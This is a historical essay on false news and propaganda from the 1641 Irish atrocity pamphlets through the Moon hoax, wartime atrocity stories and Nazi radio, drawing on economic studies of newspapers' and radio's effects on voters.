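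It is hard to say how much of this the pamphlets caused. Parliament first acted on official letters, several weeks before the atrocity stories reached their height, and Pym's allies had their own reasons to want control of the army. The news reached every part of England, so there is no unexposed area to compare with, and nobody can calculate anything like a persuasion rate. Haffemayer calls the coverage a catalyst for existing divisions, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim. Shagan (1997) supports this view in *Constructing Discord* by showing that the pamphleteers disagreed about what the rising meant. Some wrote of Protestant martyrs, others of subjects defying their king, like the peasants who followed Wat Tyler in 1381. People seem to have fitted the same event to beliefs they already held.

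Contemporaries quickly saw that much of the news was false. In 1642 Bond's *The poets knavery discouered, in all their lying pamphlets* offered a list of "above three hundred lyes" from the previous year. *A Little true forraine newes better than a great deale of domestick* complains in its full title of "spurious false newes, published daily". But the critics were pamphleteers themselves and used the same methods. The anonymous *No pamphlet, bvt a detestation aganst all such pamphlets as are printed* denounced the Irish reports as false and then offered an Irish story of its own, in "a true copy of a letter" to a merchant. Bond later forged a letter from the queen, stood in the pillory for it on 2 April 1642, and then apologized in *The poets recantation*.

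Meanwhile the reported death toll kept growing. Robert Maxwell, an Ulster clergyman, swore in August 1642 that the rebels themselves put it at 154,000, which was more than the number of British settlers in Ulster. An Irish judge said nearly 300,000, and rumours put it as high as 600,000. The commissioners who collected the depositions were Protestant clergymen and interviewed only Protestants. John Temple, who had been in Dublin Castle when the rising began, made the larger figures respectable by including them in a history published in 1646. Three years later Oliver Cromwell described the slaughter at Drogheda as God's judgement on people who had shed innocent blood. In December 1688, 47 years after the rising, townspeople across much of England took up arms because of a false rumour that Irish soldiers were coming to burn and kill.

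### Rival newsbooks

From November 1641 printers also sold weekly newsbooks about English politics, and during the war each side had its own. The royalists began *Mercurius Aulicus* at Oxford in January 1643. Its editor, John Berkenhead, mocked the London press for reporting victories that had not happened and the deaths of royalists who were still alive. That summer Parliament's supporters started *Mercurius Britanicus* to answer him, and each week its writers quoted passages from *Aulicus* and disputed them.

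This was a fairly pure case of shared exposure, since rivals read the same text and replied within days. It made invention riskier, because the other side's next issue might expose a false report of a battle. It helped less with questions that readers could not settle by waiting, such as what the king intended. It also did not attach a reputation to individual writers. Marchamont Nedham wrote for Parliament in *Britanicus*, for the king in *Mercurius Pragmaticus* from 1647, and for the republic that had executed the king in *Mercurius Politicus* from 1650. Other printers published counterfeit issues of *Pragmaticus*, so readers could not always be sure that an issue with that title was genuine.

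Historians disagree about who controlled the pamphlet wars. The sociologist David Zaret argues that print created public opinion as a force in politics. Subjects had petitioned rulers deferentially for relief. Once petitions were on sale, organisers competed for signatures and answered one another's texts, and politicians had to claim public support. Joad Raymond and Peacey give more weight to organised propaganda. Raymond treats the newsbooks as both products of the political crisis and weapons in it, and Peacey has traced the politicians who hired the writers. The republic, for instance, paid John Milton and John Hall to write particular works.

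Greensmith's forged petition supports Zaret, because there was no reason to fake Hertfordshire's opinion unless that opinion had value. It also suggests that Peacey's account fits the 1650s better than the winter of 1641, since two young men selling bloody news at half a crown a time did not need a politician to direct them. Mendle calls their trade tabloid journalism before the term existed, and finds that several Cambridge drop-outs worked in it.

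The new public benefited people who had never had a voice. Peacey notes that even poor cloth workers could now afford to print their case and hand it to members of Parliament. But agreement became harder. Hitchman (2017), in *'They themselves will be the Judges what commands are lawfull'*, studied the pamphlets that defended Parliament's war as lawful. In 1642 Peter Bland, a young lawyer, set out to teach readers enough law to see that Parliament was right. Within weeks he had to deny having said that it could depose the king, and he blamed a leaf that had gone missing at the printer's. Hitchman concludes that so many competing arguments eroded the legal grounds the two sides had once shared and left the parliamentary cause too divided to reach a settlement.

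### The Popish Plot

A London publisher reissued Temple's history in 1679, during a panic over another Catholic conspiracy, this one fictitious. In the late summer of 1678 Titus Oates, a disgraced clergyman whom two Jesuit colleges had expelled, told the government that Jesuits planned to murder Charles II and put his Catholic brother James on the throne. The king questioned Oates in person and caught him in obvious errors. But two discoveries then seemed to support his story. Officials found letters in which Edward Coleman, once secretary to James's wife, had asked the French king's confessor for money to advance Catholicism in England. And Sir Edmund Berry Godfrey, the magistrate who had taken Oates's sworn statement, was found dead near Primrose Hill, run through with his own sword, in a case that remains unsolved.

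Over the next three years, courts sent more than twenty men to their deaths, many on the word of Oates and informers who had joined him. Three died for Godfrey's murder on the evidence of a man who later admitted perjury. Parliament barred Catholics from both Houses until 1829.

Censorship did not prevent this. The licensing law was still in force when the executions began, and the House of Lords ordered the publication of Oates's narrative. As with the *Malleus*, the people whose job was to stop dangerous falsehoods had vouched for one. When the law lapsed in the early summer of 1679, newspapers returned as tools of the Whigs, who wanted to keep James from the throne, and of the Tories, who defended him. The Whig Benjamin Harris launched *Domestick Intelligence* in July. Within weeks Nathaniel Thompson was selling a hostile paper under the same title, and each man accused the other of counterfeiting.

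Disbelief in Oates's story began in the courtroom. In June 1679 witnesses from the Jesuit college at Saint-Omer swore that Oates had been with them in April 1678, when he claimed to have been at a plotters' meeting in London. The jury ignored them because they were Catholics, and five Jesuits were executed. A month later the queen's physician, Sir George Wakeman, was tried for planning to poison the king. A Protestant official testified that Oates had earlier denied having any evidence against Wakeman, and the jury acquitted Wakeman. Publishers sold reports of the trials and the last speeches of condemned men, nearly all of whom maintained their innocence. Sir Roger L'Estrange, the government's former press surveyor, used such material to compare the informers' contradictory statements, and from 1681 he attacked the informers several times a week in *The Observator*.

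Public trials gave critics something definite to check, which probably shortened the affair. But politics had a large part in the outcome, and people's willingness to believe the witnesses changed far more than the evidence did. In 1685, with James now king, a jury convicted Oates of perjury on much the same Saint-Omer evidence that the jury of 1679 had rejected. After the revolution of 1688 replaced James with the Protestant William III, the government released Oates and gave him a pension.

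### Licensing and Milton's reply

Parliament first responded to the false pamphlets by requiring authors' names. Four days after Greensmith's confession, the Commons revived its committee on printing and ordered printers to publish nothing without the author's name and consent, as the journal on British History Online shows. A printer who broke the rule would answer for the work as if he had written it. This left people free to publish but made someone responsible for each work. The House had little means of enforcing the order, and pamphlets kept appearing in large numbers.

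In June 1643 Parliament went back to licensing. Mendle shows that the Stationers had lobbied for the ordinance, and that critics could hardly tell it from the Star Chamber decree of 1637. Milton, one of these critics, published *Areopagitica* without a licence in November 1644 to argue for repeal. He objected that licensing treated learned authors like schoolboys, and that no educated person would want the tedious work of a licenser, so the job would fall to the ignorant. Licensing also did not work, because Londoners could still buy *Mercurius Aulicus*. His main argument was that people find truth by testing it against error, and that truth would win in a free and open fight.

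Milton's support for a free press had limits. He would not have tolerated Catholic books, he accepted punishment after publication, and he thought the earlier rule about names was enough. By 1651 he was licensing *Mercurius Politicus* for the republic.

The Irish stories count against his confidence in truth. Critics were free to attack them in print without a licenser's approval and did so within months, yet the inflated death toll survived for generations. The stories count at least as heavily against licensing, because Parliament chose one of the people who had spread them as a licenser in 1643. He was James Cranford, who had compiled *The Teares of Ireland* (1642), the best-illustrated of the atrocity books. Two years after his appointment he spread a false rumour that several lords were about to betray Parliament, and spent a month in the Tower for it.

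Later governments controlled the press more effectively. Cromwell's regime gave official newsbooks a monopoly in 1655. After the monarchy returned in 1660, L'Estrange hunted down illegal printers, and from 1665 the official *London Gazette* had a near-monopoly on printed news. Readers who wanted more went back to handwritten newsletters, often available in coffeehouses, which the government then tried to suppress or license. Control of printing could keep hostile news out of print, but it gave people no reason to trust the news that was still printed.

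### After licensing

Parliament let the licensing law lapse for good in 1695. Members complained mostly about the Stationers' monopoly and the searching of private houses, and Milton's argument about truth played little part. New papers appeared within weeks, and London had a daily by 1702.

The government could still use the law of seditious libel to prosecute writers who brought it into contempt. Truth was no defence, on the reasoning that a true accusation could disturb the peace as much as a false one. In 1703 a court put Daniel Defoe in the pillory for a satire in which he posed as an extreme churchman and recommended destroying religious dissenters. Powerful individuals could also sue. James won £100,000 in damages from Oates in 1684, years after Oates's accusations had led to men's deaths. The threat of legal action made writers careful about ministers and other powerful men, but a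 lie about Catholics in general carried no such risk.

The Stamp Act of 1712 raised the cost of entering the newspaper trade. It imposed a tax of a halfpenny on a half-sheet newspaper, a penny on a full sheet and a shilling on each advertisement. Several papers closed, and *The Spectator*, a widely admired periodical, doubled its price and ended within months. Publishers soon found that a paper of a sheet and a half counted as a pamphlet and was taxed far less. Parliament did not close this loophole until 1725. The tax raised money and reduced the number of papers, but it applied equally to accurate and inaccurate ones.

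Of these measures, only those that attached a name to a text had much to do with trust. A pamphleteer could lie once and disappear, but the owner of a periodical had to sell the next issue to the same readers. *The Daily Courant*, which began in 1702, used its trustworthiness as a selling point. Its editor promised to name the foreign paper each item came from and to leave out comment, on the assumption that readers had sense enough to reflect for themselves. Naming the source gave readers a way to check the news, which neither a licence nor a tax provided. This was still far from professional journalism, and many papers earned their readers' loyalty by being reliably Whig or Tory.

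The historian Mark Knights finds that people in these decades doubted that the problem was solved. Parties fought ten general elections between 1695 and 1715 and accused each other of deceiving the voters, and writers on both sides feared that the public could no longer tell truth from misrepresentation. Some answered by promoting an ideal of polite and reasonable argument, which *The Spectator* did much to spread. Parliament responded in 1716 by extending the maximum time between general elections from three years to seven.

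## Mass newspapers, the telegraph and war propaganda, 1830 to 1930

Britain taxed newspapers until 1855, and the cheap daily paper first succeeded in the United States. In 1830 a New York paper cost six cents and usually sold fewer than 2,000 copies, either to businessmen or to supporters of the party that funded it. The printer Benjamin Day started the *New York Sun* in 1833 at one cent. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Great Moon Hoax* attributes the success of such papers to steam-driven presses, which could print tens of thousands of copies cheaply, and to cities with enough people to buy them. Boys shouted the headlines in the street, and advertisers paid to reach the papers' many readers. Papers that depended on a large readership no longer had to please a party, but they did have to be interesting, and an invented story could interest readers as much as an accurate one.

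### The Moon hoax

For six days from 25 August 1835 the *Sun* printed what it called extracts from a Scottish scientific journal. They reported that the astronomer Sir John Herschel, working at the Cape of Good Hope, had built an enormous telescope and seen bison, two-legged beavers and winged people on the Moon. Herschel was a real astronomer and was at the Cape, but he knew nothing about the story, which Richard Adams Locke, a reporter on the *Sun*, had made up.

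The *Sun* made its money from the hoax by selling a pamphlet of the whole series, priced at one shilling, which reportedly sold 60,000 copies in less than a month. A New York shilling was an eighth of a dollar, so the pamphlet would have brought in about $7,500, as much as the *Sun* could earn from more than six weeks of papers at full price. Historians long repeated that the hoax also sharply raised the paper's circulation, but the 19,360 copies the *Sun* boasted of selling on 28 August were fewer than the 26,000 it had claimed two weeks earlier, on a day when a fire had put its main rival out of action.

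Of eleven New York papers whose reactions to the affair are reasonably clear, seven were sceptical. This suggests that people who later wrote from memory that nearly everyone had believed it were wrong. The *Sun* hid the scepticism by quoting the other papers selectively. It printed the *Commercial Advertiser*'s remark that the text showed "marks of transatlantic origin" but left out the sentence before, which said that any man of common sense would see the deception.

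The hoax was exposed quickly because every editor in the city could read the same text, and the rival *Herald* soon named Locke as the author. But the exposure did the *Sun* very little harm. Most papers admired its ingenuity, and the *Herald*'s editor gave up his attacks when the public showed no interest. According to American Heritage's *A View Of The Moon From The Sun* (2024), the *Sun* admitted the deception in mid-September and took credit for distracting people from the quarrel over slavery. A false story can hurt a paper's reputation only if readers buy the paper for accurate news, and in 1835 many bought papers for amusement.

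### From party organs to papers that sold accuracy

Publishing kept getting cheaper for the rest of the century. When the *New York Times* began in 1851, a four-page copy sold for a cent, about what its newsprint cost. Manufacturers then learned to make newsprint from wood pulp instead of rags, and by 1910 its real price was a fifth of the 1870 level. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, estimate that the cost of printing machinery per page fell to a fifteenth of its 1870 level by 1890. Daily circulation in the United States rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. But a fast press cost $40,000 to $80,000 by the 1890s, so the owner of a large paper had far more to lose than the pamphleteers of 1641.

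Over the same period, American papers loosened their ties to political parties. In 1870, 11% of big-city dailies called themselves independent. By 1920, 62% did, and those papers had 73% of the circulation. The 62% includes papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat". Without them, the share is 40%.

A newspaper's label proves little about what it prints, so the three economists also counted words. In the 1850s "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s about a thirtieth as often. Most of the newspapers counted came from small towns. Charged language had also become rarer in books, but about half a century earlier, so a general change in taste does not easily explain its decline in newspapers.

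The study's best evidence comes from two scandals fifty years apart. In 1872 the *Sun* published a letter suggesting that a congressman had sold colleagues cheap stock in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company. Eight of the 17 newspapers studied supported President Grant, whose allies the letter named. Four of the eight did not report the letter in the following weeks, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Words for lying appeared on average 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs of the pro-Grant papers' articles, compared with 0.3 times in papers hostile to Grant.

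That kind of language had almost vanished from the news pages by the Teapot Dome affair of 1922, in which the interior secretary leased naval oil reserves to two oilmen and took loans from both. But some papers still suppressed news. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks after the story broke. By then, though, most readers could buy a paper that wasn't tied to a party. The share of large cities with a daily that had only party papers fell from 78% in 1870 to about 15% in 1920.

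Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a simple model. Suppose a story attracts C extra readers, each of whom brings in a in advertising and costs c to supply with a copy. The story also has a political value θ, which is negative if it hurts the owner's side, and r measures how much the owner cares about that. The paper prints the story when

C(a − c) + rθ > 0

An owner who would give up $50 to protect a political party leaves out a scandal that would attract 1,000 extra readers worth a cent each, because printing it earns only $10. If the scandal would attract 10,000 extra readers, printing it earns $100, and the owner prints it. Growing cities increased the number of extra readers a scandal could attract. So did competition, because readers with a choice could abandon a paper that hid the news. Advertising raised the revenue from each reader, and wood pulp lowered the cost of each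 copy.

The evidence fits the model fairly well. Independent papers gained most in the cities that grew most, and population growth accounts for about a third of their rise. The other causes are hard to separate because they changed together. Petrova (2009) isolated the effect of advertising revenue by using local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected what papers could charge advertisers. This analysis also showed that places with higher advertising revenue had more independent papers.

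But in the model, papers cannot invent stories, and the Moon hoax shows that they could. The *New York Herald* had an enormous circulation, yet it covered Crédit Mobilier remarkably badly. Commercial pressure gave owners a reason to print facts that embarrassed a party, but no reason to print only facts.

Part of the remedy came as journalism grew more professional. Before the 1840s papers rarely employed full-time reporters, but by the 1870s a typical big-city daily had perhaps two dozen reporters. New York papers founded the Associated Press in the 1840s to share telegraph costs. It came to serve papers of every party, which gave it a reason to keep its reports plain. The University of Missouri opened a school of journalism in 1908, and in 1923 the national society of editors adopted a code calling for accuracy and impartiality.

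Nobody could enforce the code, and good intentions did not prevent large errors. In *A Test of the News* (1920), the journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz examined the *New York Times*'s coverage of the Russian Revolution and counted 91 statements that the Bolshevik government had fallen or was about to fall.

### What newspapers and the telegraph did to voters

The first American telegraph line opened between Washington and Baltimore in May 1844. Until then news had travelled no faster than the mail, and in 1805 a New Orleans editor admitted that he hardly knew how to fill his paper without it. Wang (2020), in *Technology, Media, and Political Change*, treats the spread of the telegraph as a natural experiment. Sending ten words from Pittsburgh to Washington cost 50 cents, ten times the price of a letter, so only big-city dailies could afford telegraphed news, and small-town weeklies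 copied it from them. How quickly Washington news reached a town therefore depended on the town's distance from the nearest daily on the network, which the town did not control. Fayette, Missouri, had no telegraph, but the delay in its Washington news fell from 14 days to 6 as the wires reached St. Louis.

For every 100 miles by which that distance shrank between 1840 and 1852, turnout in presidential elections rose by about 1.2 percentage points. Turnout in House elections, for which news from Washington mattered less, did not change, so it is unlikely that the better-connected counties were simply becoming more interested in politics. In 99 small-town papers, each 100-mile reduction led to about 5% more mentions of Congress, 10% more of slavery and 5% fewer of the paper's own town. Readers in distant places were increasingly getting the same news, but this did not make them agree. In 1861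 the country went to war over slavery, one of the subjects whose coverage had grown most.

In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2008) compare counties where a daily newspaper opened or closed with others in the same state and year, concentrating on 1869 to 1928. One more paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and a county's first paper raised it by one point. They calculate that reading a newspaper made a person four percentage points more likely to vote. Trade and financial papers opened and closed for the same commercial reasons, but this had no effect on turnout.

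They found no effect on which party people voted for. A Republican paper's arrival left the Republican share of the presidential vote almost unchanged. The data rule out partisan papers converting 3% or more of their readers, compared with the 10 to 20% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow report for later partisan news.

Readers may have learned to discount papers that openly declared a party. Or the papers may have chosen the party their readers already supported, leaving few people to convert. The results fit both explanations. They also provide little evidence about the effect of stories that papers everywhere carried at once, because the method relies on differences between counties. The most famous claim about the power of the press in this period is about such a story.

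### The yellow press and the war with Spain

In the 1890s Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* and William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* competed for readers with stories of crime and scandal under huge headlines. Both ran a cartoon about a boy called the Yellow Kid, and critics coined the term "yellow journalism" from it (Library of Congress, 2024). Cuba was in revolt against Spain when the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 of its crew. Both papers blamed Spain for the explosion.

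A naval inquiry concluded that an external explosion had probably sunk the ship, but did not say who was responsible. According to Teaching American History's *The Spanish-American War*, most naval historians now suspect a fire in a coal store. The United States was at war with Spain by the end of April. In the familiar account, given by the Columbia Journalism Review, the two papers fed the public's "bellicose hysteria" with exaggerated and invented reports.

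The historian W. Joseph Campbell has spent years disputing the claim that the yellow press caused the war with Spain. Campbell (2015), in *No, 'Salon' — Hearst's yellow journalism didn't cause war with Spain*, finds no sign of its influence in cabinet members' diaries or diplomats' letters, and gives more weight to the humanitarian disaster in Cuba. He objects that people who blame Hearst almost never explain how the contents of Hearst's newspapers became government policy.

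There is strong evidence that President McKinley's officials did not take their cue from the headlines. The evidence is weaker against the claim that the yellow papers angered readers, who put pressure on Congress, which then put pressure on McKinley. But that claim needs evidence that the papers changed opinion, for instance that support for war was higher where more people read them. Without such evidence, the most defensible view is that the papers amplified a demand for war that had other causes.

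The claim has probably lasted because it makes a good story. Exaggerated accounts of a medium's power can spread in much the same way as the falsehoods they describe. Another good story is that of the telegram in which Hearst supposedly promised an artist in Cuba that he would "furnish the war". No one has found the telegram, and the journalist who first reported it in 1901 did not say how he knew about it.

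### Atrocity stories, true and invented

Governments tightened their control of the news in 1914. Within hours of declaring war, Britain cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cables, and most news from the front then reached American papers through London. The cable network had brought distant readers closer to events, but it also allowed whoever controlled the cables to restrict the news.

The most serious British reports of German atrocities in 1914 were broadly true. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer estimate in *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001) that German troops deliberately killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France between August and October. At Dinant they killed 674 people, and at Louvain they burned the university library. The soldiers believed, almost always wrongly, that civilians were shooting at them. German newspapers encouraged this belief with invented stories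 of Belgians gouging out the eyes of wounded men.

In May 1915 a British committee under Viscount Bryce, a scholar and former ambassador whom Americans respected, published a report based on some 1,200 statements, many from Belgian refugees. The witnesses were not under oath, and the committee did not question them itself. The report was right about the mass shootings, but it also included lurid, unconfirmed tales of mutilation. Newspapers and posters showed Belgian children whose hands German soldiers had supposedly cut off, but investigators who looked for such children found none.

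In April 1917 British papers reported that the Germans were boiling down their own dead soldiers for fat. The story drew on a German article about a *Kadaver* factory, but *Kadaver* normally means an animal carcass. As with the Irish rising of 1641, people added invented stories to accounts of real killings, and a trusted source vouched for the mixture.

This time the correction came within a decade. In 1925 newspapers reported that John Charteris, a wartime chief of British army intelligence, had said at a dinner in New York that he started the corpse story by switching the captions on two photographs. Charteris denied saying so, and historians doubt that he invented the story. That December the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that he accepted Germany's denial. Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour politician who had opposed the war, collected dozens of such cases in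 *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928), which sold widely.

Ponsonby and other critics were right that the stories about the corpse factory and the severed hands were false. But Horne and Kramer show that exposing these stories also discredited the true reports, and many people in Britain and America came to believe that the Belgian massacres, which did happen, had been invented too. Americans became determined not to be fooled again, which later helped give rise to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which taught people to recognise persuasion techniques.

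### Disbelief in the next war

In December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned Germany's extermination of the Jews. When Gallup asked Americans the following month about reports that two million Jews had been killed, only 47% thought the reports were true, 29% called them a rumour, and the rest had no opinion. In late 1944 about three quarters accepted that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps, but the most common estimate of the number was 100,000 or fewer.

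In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired the committee that assessed Britain's intelligence, advised against publicly endorsing reports of gas chambers. He wrote in government papers that they reminded him of the First World War story about making fat from corpses, a lie that had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes. Although he recognized that danger, he was making the same mistake, because the reports of gas chambers were true. Britain and the United States removed the reference to gas chambers from a declaration they issued that month.

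The memory of 1917 was one of several causes of this disbelief. Cavendish-Bentinck also wrote that Poles and Jews exaggerated German atrocities, which was prejudice more than caution. The killing was unprecedented in scale, and much of it took place where no Allied reporter could go. The BBC turned down Alexander Werth's report from the captured camp at Majdanek in 1944, suspecting a Soviet propaganda stunt, and Soviet authorities had lied about other massacres. No one can calculate how many more people would have believed the reports without the corpse factory story. It is also unclear whether belief would have saved many lives, since Allied governments had other reasons for giving rescue a low priority.

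Still, officials and journalists cited the earlier fabrications as grounds for doubt while the killing was going on, which is unusually direct evidence that scepticism learned from past lies can do harm. They judged reports by their resemblance to those lies, as people now do when they dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made. They gave too little weight to the evidence, although Polish couriers, escaped prisoners and intercepted German messages had supplied a good deal of it by 1943.

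General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in western Europe, tried to counter the doubt with witnesses the public already trusted. After visiting the camp at Ohrdruf in April 1945, he asked Washington to send members of Congress and newspaper editors to see the camps. He said he had gone in person so that he could testify if anyone ever dismissed the reports as "propaganda".

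## Radio and the Nazi rise to power, 1923 to 1945

The government that built those camps had controlled German radio since January 1933. That August its propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they did, without the radio and the airplane. The evidence supports only part of this claim, though writers have often quoted it as proof of what a new medium can do. For more than three years before Hitler became chancellor, ministers used the radio to campaign against the Nazis, which apparently cost the party votes. Radio began to win votes for the Nazis only after they took it over.

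### How the state came to control the radio

In 1923 and 1924 the German post office and private investors founded nine regional broadcasting companies. Hans Bredow, the official responsible for radio, hoped that music and education would bring Germans together after the First World War, and feared that political broadcasts would divide them. In *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (2019), the historian Heidi Tworek describes how this fear led officials to tighten their supervision. The state took a majority stake in the agency that produced political news, and a 1926 regulation banned party politics from the air. During the 1928 election campaign the stations carried no electioneering. Other countries had similar hopes for radio. In *The Savior of the Nation?*, Tworek finds surprising similarities between American, British and German radio in the 1920s.

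The audience grew quickly, although a subscription cost two marks a month, about as much as a newspaper. The Berlin region had 220,592 subscribers at the end of 1924 and just over a million at the end of 1932, according to the Deutsches Rundfunkarchiv, the German broadcasting archive.

The government dropped its neutrality in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against paying war reparations. Ministers opposed it on the air, and for the next three years they and their allies had the radio largely to themselves. Before the presidential election of spring 1932, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could broadcast. The Nazis got three slots in that summer's campaign, while the chancellor, Franz von Papen, was seeking their support, and none in the autumn campaign. The Communists got none in either.

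Giesecke (1932) wrote in *Broadcasting in Germany*, published in the BBC's yearbook for 1932, that separate companies ran German radio, unlike British radio. Papen ended that arrangement in November 1932. He nationalised the broadcasting companies, appointed commissioners to supervise every programme and reserved daily airtime for the government (German History in Documents and Images, *Die Richtlinien für die Neuordnung des Rundfunks*).

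On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, and Hitler's government inherited this system. The state already controlled both the transmitters and the programmes, so the Nazis could get on the air without buying a station or passing a law. Tworek (2020), in *Policy Lessons from Five Historical Patterns in Information Manipulation*, calls this the unintended result of rules officials had written to save democracy. The Nazis later imprisoned Bredow.

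A more loosely controlled radio system might not have resisted the Nazis for long. Newspapers had many owners, yet the Nazis had closed all the independent ones by the summer of 1933. But even a short delay in taking over the radio could have mattered, because the last election in which other parties could compete took place only five weeks after Hitler's appointment.

The republic had also tried to control the press, with less success. Between 1930 and 1932 the authorities banned editions of newspapers 284 times, including 99 bans on Nazi papers. From December 1929 Prussia refused to supply official news to three papers owned by the nationalist Alfred Hugenberg, hoping their readers would switch to other papers. Tworek finds that the bans had no measurable effect on readership. Readers could keep buying a paper without official news for its other content, but radio listeners could hear a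 banned party only if a station broadcast it.

### Turning transmitters into a natural experiment

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used the two changes in what stations broadcast, in 1929 and January 1933, to estimate the effect of radio on votes. If radio affected votes, districts with good reception should have moved away from the Nazis after the first change and towards them after the second, compared with other districts.

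The economists entered the location, frequency and power of every transmitter, along with the terrain, into an engineering model that predicted signal strength in more than 900 districts at each election. A strong signal does not prove that anyone was listening, so they compared these predictions with the number of paid subscriptions in each district, using surviving records from April 1931, 1932 and 1933. The relationship was S-shaped, with subscriptions rising mainly in the middle range, because a better signal brought no new subscribers where reception was still too poor or already good. They used this curve to convert signal strength into a predicted share of households with a subscription.

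They then estimated an equation of this form for each of the two changes:

change in Nazi vote share = a + b × predicted subscription share + other factors

The other factors included population, distance from the nearest large city, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes in 1924, and the economists compared districts only within the same electoral region. Between the elections of 1928 and September 1930, b was −0.217, so the Nazi vote share grew by about 2.2 percentage points less in a district where the predicted share of households with a radio subscription was ten points higher. Between November 1932 and March 1933, b was +0.128, so the same difference in predicted subscriptions added about 1.3 points to the Nazis' gain.

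This natural experiment is less clean than one in which only hills block the signal. Much of Germany is flat, so signal strength varied mostly with distance from transmitters, which engineers had placed where they would reach the most people. Places near a transmitter might have disliked the Nazis for other reasons, but two checks make that less likely to explain the results. Signal strength did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. And when the economists fixed signal strength at its level in any single year, radio's effect still changed from negative to positive in 1933. A permanent difference between places with strong and weak signals would not produce that reversal.

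A temporary difference between places could still explain the reversal. If the party had lagged in places with good reception, for whatever reason, it had more voters left to win there once it was in office. The reversal is good evidence that the content of broadcasts mattered, but part of it may have come from the party catching up.

### Two elections without radio

To estimate what would have happened without radio, Adena and colleagues set the predicted subscription share to zero everywhere. In September 1930 the average district had a predicted share of 18.8%. Multiplying this by 0.217 gives 4.1 percentage points, so without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2%. They would have finished close behind the Social Democrats, the largest party, who won 24.5%, and had a stronger claim to office more than two years before Hitler became chancellor.

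The same method gives a smaller figure for March 1933. Multiplying the average predicted share of 22.8% by 0.128 gives 2.9 points, so the Nazis would have won 41.0% without radio after January instead of 43.9%. That is about a quarter of what they had gained since November. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before the five-week campaign, but he spoke on it 16 times during those weeks. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all, compared with four in the previous ten years. The Nazis kept every other party off the air except their nationalist coalition partner.

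The coalition won about 52% of the vote, so losing 2.9 points could have left it just short of a majority, provided the votes did not go to the Nazis' coalition partner. This probably would not have saved the republic, because the government was already arresting Communist leaders and soon kept the Communist deputies out of parliament, which gave it a majority anyway.

Both estimates require some extrapolation because no district was without radio. Even the district with the fewest listeners in 1931 had more than four subscriptions per hundred households. The estimate for 1933 also measures a switch from broadcasts against the Nazis to broadcasts for them, so some of the 2.9 points may come from the end of the government's campaign against Hitler rather than from anything Hitler said.

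The persuasion rates are even less certain. Assuming that four voters listened to each registered set, the economists calculate a rate of 36.8% for the 1930 message not to vote for extremists and 9.8% for the Nazi message of 1933. Talking people out of voting for a party is easier than talking them into it, because those who are put off can stay at home. The 1933 campaign was also shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In one version, an increase of 2.3 percentage points in the share of subscribing households cut the Nazi vote by 4.9 points, which is possible only if the broadcasts influenced many people outside those households. The evidence that radio first hurt the Nazis and then helped them is much stronger than the evidence for the size of either effect.

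Radio was also only one of several things that changed in those weeks. After the Reichstag building burned in late February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties. The Nazis banned Communist and Socialist newspapers and attacked Social Democratic meetings. Comparing districts removes the effect of anything that hit the whole country equally, but not the effect of terror that was worse in places with good reception, or of terror and radio reinforcing each other. Listeners had less reason to doubt a speech about a Communist threat when Communists had no newspaper in which to answer it, and hearing Hitler every few days may have made resistance seem hopeless to his opponents. The 2.9 points are therefore an estimate of what radio added to a campaign that was already violent and unequal, not of what five weeks of the same speeches would have done in a free election.

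### Joining the party and denouncing neighbours

Radio had no detectable effect on how many people joined the Nazi Party in 1932. In early 1933, more people joined in places with better reception, and Adena and colleagues estimate that radio accounted for 58% of new members in those months. So many people applied that the party stopped admitting members that May. Radio did not necessarily make believers of everyone it brought in, since a broadcast could attract opportunists simply by showing that Hitler was there to stay.

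Votes under a dictatorship reveal little, so for the later 1930s the economists used three signs of hostility towards Jews. They counted the Jews deported from each city up to 1942, the antisemitic letters its residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and attacks on its synagogues in the pogrom of November 1938. They treated deportations as a measure of local hostility because most secret police cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a neighbour. This measure is imperfect because the state began deporting German Jews en masse in October 1941 and no longer needed neighbours to report them.

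Cities with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. Signal strength had no clear effect on synagogue attacks, which party officials had organised. The absolute numbers were small, averaging 11.7 deportations and fewer than two letters per city, but the regime imprisoned the people it deported and killed many of them.

### Where propaganda backfired

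Cities differed widely from these averages, and radio had a larger effect in places that were already hostile to Jews. To measure how antisemitic a city had been long before the Nazis, the economists used records of whether its people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In cities with a medieval pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The economists also found a larger effect in hostile places when they used a more recent measure, the vote for an extreme nationalist party in 1924.

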